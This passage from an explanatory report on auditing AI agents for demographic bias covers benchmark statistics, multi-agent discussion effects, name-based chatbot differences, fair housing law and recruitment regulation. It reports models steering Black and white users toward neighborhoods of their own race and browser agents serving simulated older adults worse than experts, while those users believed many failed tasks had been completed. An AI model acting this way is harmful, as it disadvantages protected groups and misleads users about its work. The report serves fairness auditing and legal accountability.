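Dividing by 2.25 corrects enough if the noise follows a bell curve. Morla and colleagues used a method that doesn't need this assumption. They repeated identical calls, recorded how far each score was from the average of its repeats, and built artificial groups of six from these deviations. They used the average spread of these groups as the denominator. They also adjusted the deviations to match each profile's noise, because mixing steady and erratic profiles makes the expected spread too large and can hide a real disparity.

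A small bias that always affects the same group may barely widen the spread, so the researchers added a second test. They shuffled the six scores within each profile 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled group averages differed at least as much as the real ones. If names don't affect the scores, every arrangement of a profile's six scores is equally likely, so the test is valid however the noise is distributed. The test has to use group averages rather than the spread, because shuffling a profile's scores doesn't change their spread.

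### What AgentFairBench found

The main results cover 34 combinations of model, area and condition. In 11, all on Llama, the model repeated itself so exactly that the noise was close to zero and the corrected ratio was unusable or undefined. Among the other 23, the median ratio was 0.88. Only two, both on Llama, had a confidence interval entirely above 1, and the shuffling test found no consistent order of groups in either.

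The shuffling test found significant differences in four hiring combinations after correction for multiple tests: two from Sonnet, one from Fable and one from Llama. Profiles with white men's names had the lowest average score in all four. The highest and lowest group averages differed by 1.44 to 2.67 points out of 100. The standard deviation among groups was 0.16 to 0.31 times the standard deviation between identical calls. None of the lending or triage combinations showed a significant difference.

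The direction of this effect is uncertain. Haiku's result came close to significance when it reasoned step by step, and in that condition Black men's names had the lowest average, with the widest gap in the study (4.54 points). As further evidence, the researchers report that white men's names came last in both halves of the hiring profiles when they pooled the conditions. Their p-value of 0.028 is the 1-in-36 chance that one particular group comes last twice. But nobody had predicted which group that would be, and the chance that the same group, whichever it is, comes last twice is one in six.

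The impact ratio fell below 0.8 in one combination. When Sonnet decided directly, it advanced profiles with white men's names in 24 of 48 decisions (50.0%) and those with Black women's names in 31 of 48 (64.6%), a ratio of 0.77. Advancing one more profile with a white man's name would have raised the ratio to 0.81.

The study could have missed moderate effects. With 24 profiles and two runs of each, it had a 98% chance of detecting a shift of 0.8 noise standard deviations in one group, but only a 66% chance for a shift of 0.5. The researchers recommend 36 profiles and three runs. Haiku also approved 94% of the borderline loan applications, which left little room for names to change its decisions. A clinician who reviewed the triage profiles objected that triage ranks patients rather than turning them away, so one of the three areas lacked a clearly favorable outcome even in this controlled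 test.

AgentFairBench is closer to the résumé tests in the previous section than its name suggests, because every condition is a single model call. The model writes both the advocate's and the skeptic's parts in one answer, and if it requests more information, it receives none and still decides. The disparity generally didn't grow as the conditions became more elaborate. An auditor can infer little from that about an agent that runs searches and acts on the results, because a small difference in the first query can change the later steps.

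### When several models decide together

Some agents consist of several models that exchange messages. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) built 20 such systems, in which three different models discussed each case for up to five rounds. They tried two discussion formats. Twelve systems predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and eight predicted whether a bank customer was a high credit risk. The researchers measured how much each system's accuracy differed between men and women, and compared this gap with that of each of its three models working alone.

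| Members | Members' gaps alone (percentage points) | Gap after discussion, in each format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 10.9, 10.8, 11.5 | 13.3, 13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 9.5, 10.8, 10.9 | 9.2, 7.7 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.9, 15.8, 8.0 | 8.0, 9.9 |

Discussion usually narrowed the accuracy gap slightly, with a median reduction of 3% for income and 8% for credit. But in the worst 1% of comparisons the gap more than doubled, and for income the gap in precision (the share of positive predictions that were right) grew about tenfold.

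Chance may explain some of these changes. The income test used 488 people, and about a third of the people in the full dataset are women. If the sample was similar, different answers about three women would move the gap by almost 2 points, which is the difference between the first system in the table and its worst member. A proportional change can also look large when the starting gap is small, since going from half a point to 5 points is a tenfold increase. Testing the whole system is still good advice, because an employer that had tested only the three members couldn't have known whether discussion would widen or narrow the gap.

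A new procedure can also change which applicants advance without changing how many do. Gao and Jiang (2026), in *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, screened 600 constructed pairs of résumés and jobs in two ways: with a single model call that read both documents, and with an employer's agent that questioned a candidate's agent. With GPT-5.5, the two-agent version advanced 42 borderline applications that the single call had rejected, and rejected six strong ones that the single call had advanced.

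The researchers then lowered the single call's cut-off until both methods advanced similar numbers of borderline applications. The single call consistently advanced 43 of them and the two agents consistently advanced 36, but only 24 applications were in both groups. The study has no demographic data, so it can't show whether either method is fairer, but it does show that an impact ratio for the single call wouldn't apply to the two agents that replace it, even though both methods use the same model and advance about as many people.

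### Advice that depends on who asks

In the studies so far, a model judges someone other than its user, but an assistant can also serve some of its own users worse than others. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) studied this in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, using real conversations. ChatGPT can remember a user's name, so they replayed the opening message of many chats under different names and had a language model compare the replies. They covered six models, 66 common tasks, two genders and four racial groups.

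One message was a request for "5" projects for "ECE," which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The share of replies about each field varied with the user's name. This difference disappeared when the request was for "some" projects instead of "5."

The study found no significant differences in the quality of replies. Overall, less than 0.1% of reply pairs reinforced a harmful gender stereotype, but the rate was higher in open-ended tasks. For story writing, it was above 2% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and below 1% with the other models. Human raters largely agreed with the language model's judgments about gender but less so about race, so the evidence on race is weaker.

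The method can't replay a whole conversation, because a different first reply might change what the user writes next. It also leaves out differences in what people ask for and how they write. An agent's work may depend on both, so a low rate for first replies doesn't show that long tasks go equally well for everyone.

Housing advice is a harder test, because neighborhoods differ so much by race. The Fair Housing Act prohibits steering, which means directing home-seekers toward or away from areas because of a protected trait. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (Samad, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 audit by Liu and colleagues in which GPT-4 consistently sent Black and white users to neighborhoods where their own race was the majority. The model also often sent people with housing vouchers to areas with fewer opportunities.

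Samad and colleagues, who work at the National Fair Housing Alliance, asked seven models to recommend five zip codes in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles or New York. The prompts described the user as Black, Hispanic or white, or didn't mention race. Some prompts included nothing else, while others added preferences, such as a budget or a safe area for a family. The researchers measured the correlation between how often a model recommended a zip code to a group and that group's share of the zip code's residents.

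In every combination of city and race, at least one model steered users toward their own racial group, even when users stated no preferences. Adding preferences usually increased the number of models that steered. When users gave the same family preferences for Chicago, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 sent Black users to majority-Black zip codes on the South Side, many with low incomes and high unemployment, and sent other users mostly to the North Side. A request focused on budget and commuting produced little steering outside Houston, perhaps because it left the models less to interpret.

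The correlation alone can mislead. If a model recommended the same expensive, mostly white areas to everyone, its recommendations to white users would correlate with the white share of residents even though the user's race made no difference. Comparing each group's recommendations with those for a user of unstated race avoids this problem. The Chicago result is stronger evidence because users with the same preferences got different advice. The researchers tested older models with internet access turned off, so an assistant that searches current listings might behave differently.

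### Marking decision points in the trace

The first fix is to measure the disparity at each step where an agent narrows someone's options. In the recruiting example, the auditor would compare searches, opened profiles and messages, and would trace the disparity to the searches. The auditor could then remove one search term at a time, such as a job title more common among men, and rerun the search to see whether the gap closes.

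Xu, Jin and Li (2026), in *DUCX*, applied a similar method to an agent that answers questions about chest X-rays. For each tool, they calculated

gap for tool A = accuracy for group 1 when the agent used A − accuracy for group 2 when the agent used A.

They also compared the groups on how likely the agent was to move from one tool to another and how it worded its final answers. With four of the five language models they tried, the agent's overall accuracy differed by less than 4 percentage points between younger and older patients. But in cases where the agent used a tool that outlines parts of the image, the gap between groups was as large as 50 points.

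An overall result can hide a large problem at one step, but auditors should also check how many cases produced a gap this large. If an agent used a tool on only ten men and ten women, five extra errors would produce a 50-point gap. An agent may also use some tools only for difficult cases, which may be more common in one group. A gap for one tool is therefore a reason to investigate, and it is much better evidence of a problem if it persists when the auditor submits matched cases.

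Auditors also have to read the request and settings along with the tool's name, because counting tool calls doesn't show what each tool was used for. *Lumen-bench* (2026) gives models 21 tools with neutral names. One of them processes candidates and can filter them by qualifications or by ethnicity, and only the request and settings show which.

### Who gets contacted or questioned

An agent can burden one group more than another without changing many final results. Suppose the accommodation agent handles 200 requests from people with Hispanic names and 200 from people with white names. It asks 60 of the first group and 40 of the second for medical documents. A quarter of those asked give up, and everyone else gets the change they requested.

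| | Hispanic names | White names |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 200 | 200 |
| Asked for documents | 60 (30%) | 40 (20%) |
| Gave up | 15 | 10 |
| Granted | 185 (92.5%) | 190 (95%) |

The ratio of the grant rates is 0.97, and the difference could easily be chance (z is 1.0). The gap in requests for documents is less likely to be chance (z is 2.3) and is worth investigating. It might have a lawful explanation, since employers are allowed to ask for documents when a disability isn't obvious, and people in one group may have more hidden disabilities. The auditor can check by sending scripted requests that differ only in the name.

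AgentFairBench contains a version of this measure. When Haiku could request more information about a job candidate, it did so in 10 of 60 calls with Black women's names and 5 of 60 with white women's. These calls included repeated runs of the same 24 profiles. The shuffling test showed that chance could easily produce the differences among the six groups (p = 0.78). If the true rates for two groups were 17% and 8%, a test would need about 200 profiles per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

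For the agent that contacts candidates, the auditor can measure who receives a message, how quickly, and for which job. Sending equal numbers of messages to men and women would hide a serious problem if the agent wrote to the men about supervisor jobs and to the women about temporary ones.

### Comparing the quality of help

When an agent works for its user, an auditor can give it the same task on behalf of different people and compare how well it does. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents that use web browsers. A language model played 44 characters in four groups (experts, older adults, young adults and busy professionals). It rewrote each of 74 tasks in a character's own words and answered the agent's questions.

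On average, the agents met 69% of the requirements when given the original instructions, but only 50% for the experts and 40% for the older adults. The older adults' rate is just under 0.8 times the experts' rate, so it would fail a four-fifths test if meeting a requirement counted as selection.

Li and colleagues examined the cases where the agent did worse for a character than with the original instructions. For each requirement, they checked whether the user had raised it, whether the agent had acted on it, and whether the result met it. In 60% of these cases, the agent acted on what the user had asked for but got it wrong. In another 17%, the user had never mentioned the missing requirements. Unmentioned requirements explained 23% of the losses for older adults and 6% for experts. An auditor who looked only at the final score might blame the agent for ignoring older people, when part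 of the problem was that it didn't find out what they wanted.

Asking more questions didn't solve this. Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions concerned a requirement that the user had left out. When the researchers made GPT-6 Astra ask at least one question before acting, its score for the characters changed from 0.434 to 0.421. Showing the model the user's profile lowered its score on information tasks for older adults by 0.07.

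An agent can also score poorly for doing the right thing. In 11% of the cases with losses, the user had asked it to stop for a review, and the automatic check counted the stop as a failure. Satisfaction ratings, by contrast, can miss failures. The characters believed that 56% of failed tasks on sites such as online shops and email had been completed, and 27% after they saw what had changed on the site.

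The study can't show how real older people would fare because all its users were simulated. It also can't isolate the effect of age, because the simulated older adults had less education and lower incomes than the experts. To isolate age, an auditor would have to hold the other traits constant.

Quality scores would also miss steering. Suppose two families ask the housing assistant for three bedrooms, a rent below $2,500 and a school nearby. The assistant finds homes that meet every requirement for both, but sends the Black family to the South Side of Chicago and the white family to the North Side. Both lists would score 100%. The auditor also has to compare the lists, and repeat each request to measure how much the lists vary by chance. If two lists for the same family share four of five zip codes on average, but lists for different families share only two, race probably affected the advice.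 Each overlap is measured between two lists, so the comparison avoids the error that Morla and colleagues corrected.

### Auditing the deployment

An agent's behavior depends on its instructions, tools, memory and data as well as its model. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) reports that giving an agent an irrelevant demographic identity changed its performance on most of the tasks tested. GPT-4o mini's results fell by up to 19% when it was given a racial identity, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy in a card game fell by up to 26%. Performance on database and operating system tasks was fairly stable. So a company that gave its recruiting agent a character with a name and a background would need to test the agent with that character switched on.

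The most informative audit copies the company's whole setup, including live searches where possible, and runs it many times on matched people. Contacting real candidates for a test would be unfair to them, so the auditor can let the agent search and write messages but block it from sending them. The audit then won't show what happens after someone replies. Simulated replies could fill the gap, although the agent may respond differently to real people.

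This approach costs more than testing a model once, and the results can become outdated when the company changes a tool or an instruction. It also requires the employer's cooperation, because a vendor can't test settings it doesn't know about. A sensible compromise is to test the full setup before launch and after major changes, and to run a small set of matched cases every week. Twenty cases a week would catch only large problems at first, but after a year the company would have more than 1,000 results, which it could compare across updates.

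### What existing law covers

Existing law covers all three agents. Title VII applies to recruiting as well as hiring. A Lumen Learning textbook gives the EEOC's example of an employer that recruits by word of mouth from its mostly Hispanic workforce, which may be unlawful if most new hires are also Hispanic. An agent that looks for people who resemble current employees could have the same effect. If nobody can separate the agent's searches from its rankings and messages, a court may treat the whole process as one practice. The duty to accommodate applies whether a person or an agent reads the request. The *Workday* ruling suggests that vendors may be liable as well as employers.

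The official metrics cover much less. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2008), the Uniform Guidelines don't treat recruitment practices as selection procedures, so the four-fifths rule doesn't apply to them. The same passage explains that employers may need to recruit from groups they once excluded. DCWP, the department that enforces New York City's audit law, has confirmed that the law also leaves out recruitment.

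The distinction between recruiting and selecting is hard to defend for these agents. If the company interviews only people its agent has contacted, ignoring a profile has the same effect as rejecting an application. The company could publish a perfect impact ratio for its screening model even if the agent kept most women from reaching that model. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, a 2026 study of models that match candidates with jobs, calls such matching the dominant commercial use of language models in hiring. If that is right, the official metrics leave out a large part of the market.

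For recruiting, an auditor can fall back on the comparison with the qualified labor market that the Supreme Court used in *Hazelwood*, and on ratios for each step in the trace. For housing, Samad and colleagues note that investigators have long used paired testers, who pose as similar home-seekers of different races. Paired testing suits an assistant well because a tester can repeat the same request hundreds of times. It also doesn't depend on disparate impact, which the federal housing department proposed in 2026 to remove from its regulations. For accommodation, a reviewer still has to read individual cases, and can use the trace to see what the agent offered, what it asked for and when the person gave up.

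Few of the people affected will know that they have a complaint. Someone the recruiting agent never contacts receives no rejection, and a home-seeker sees only their own list. Employers and vendors therefore need to keep the agent's traces, including searches that led nowhere. Without them, a rejected group would struggle to identify the practice that harmed it, and the company to show a good reason for its agent's choices.
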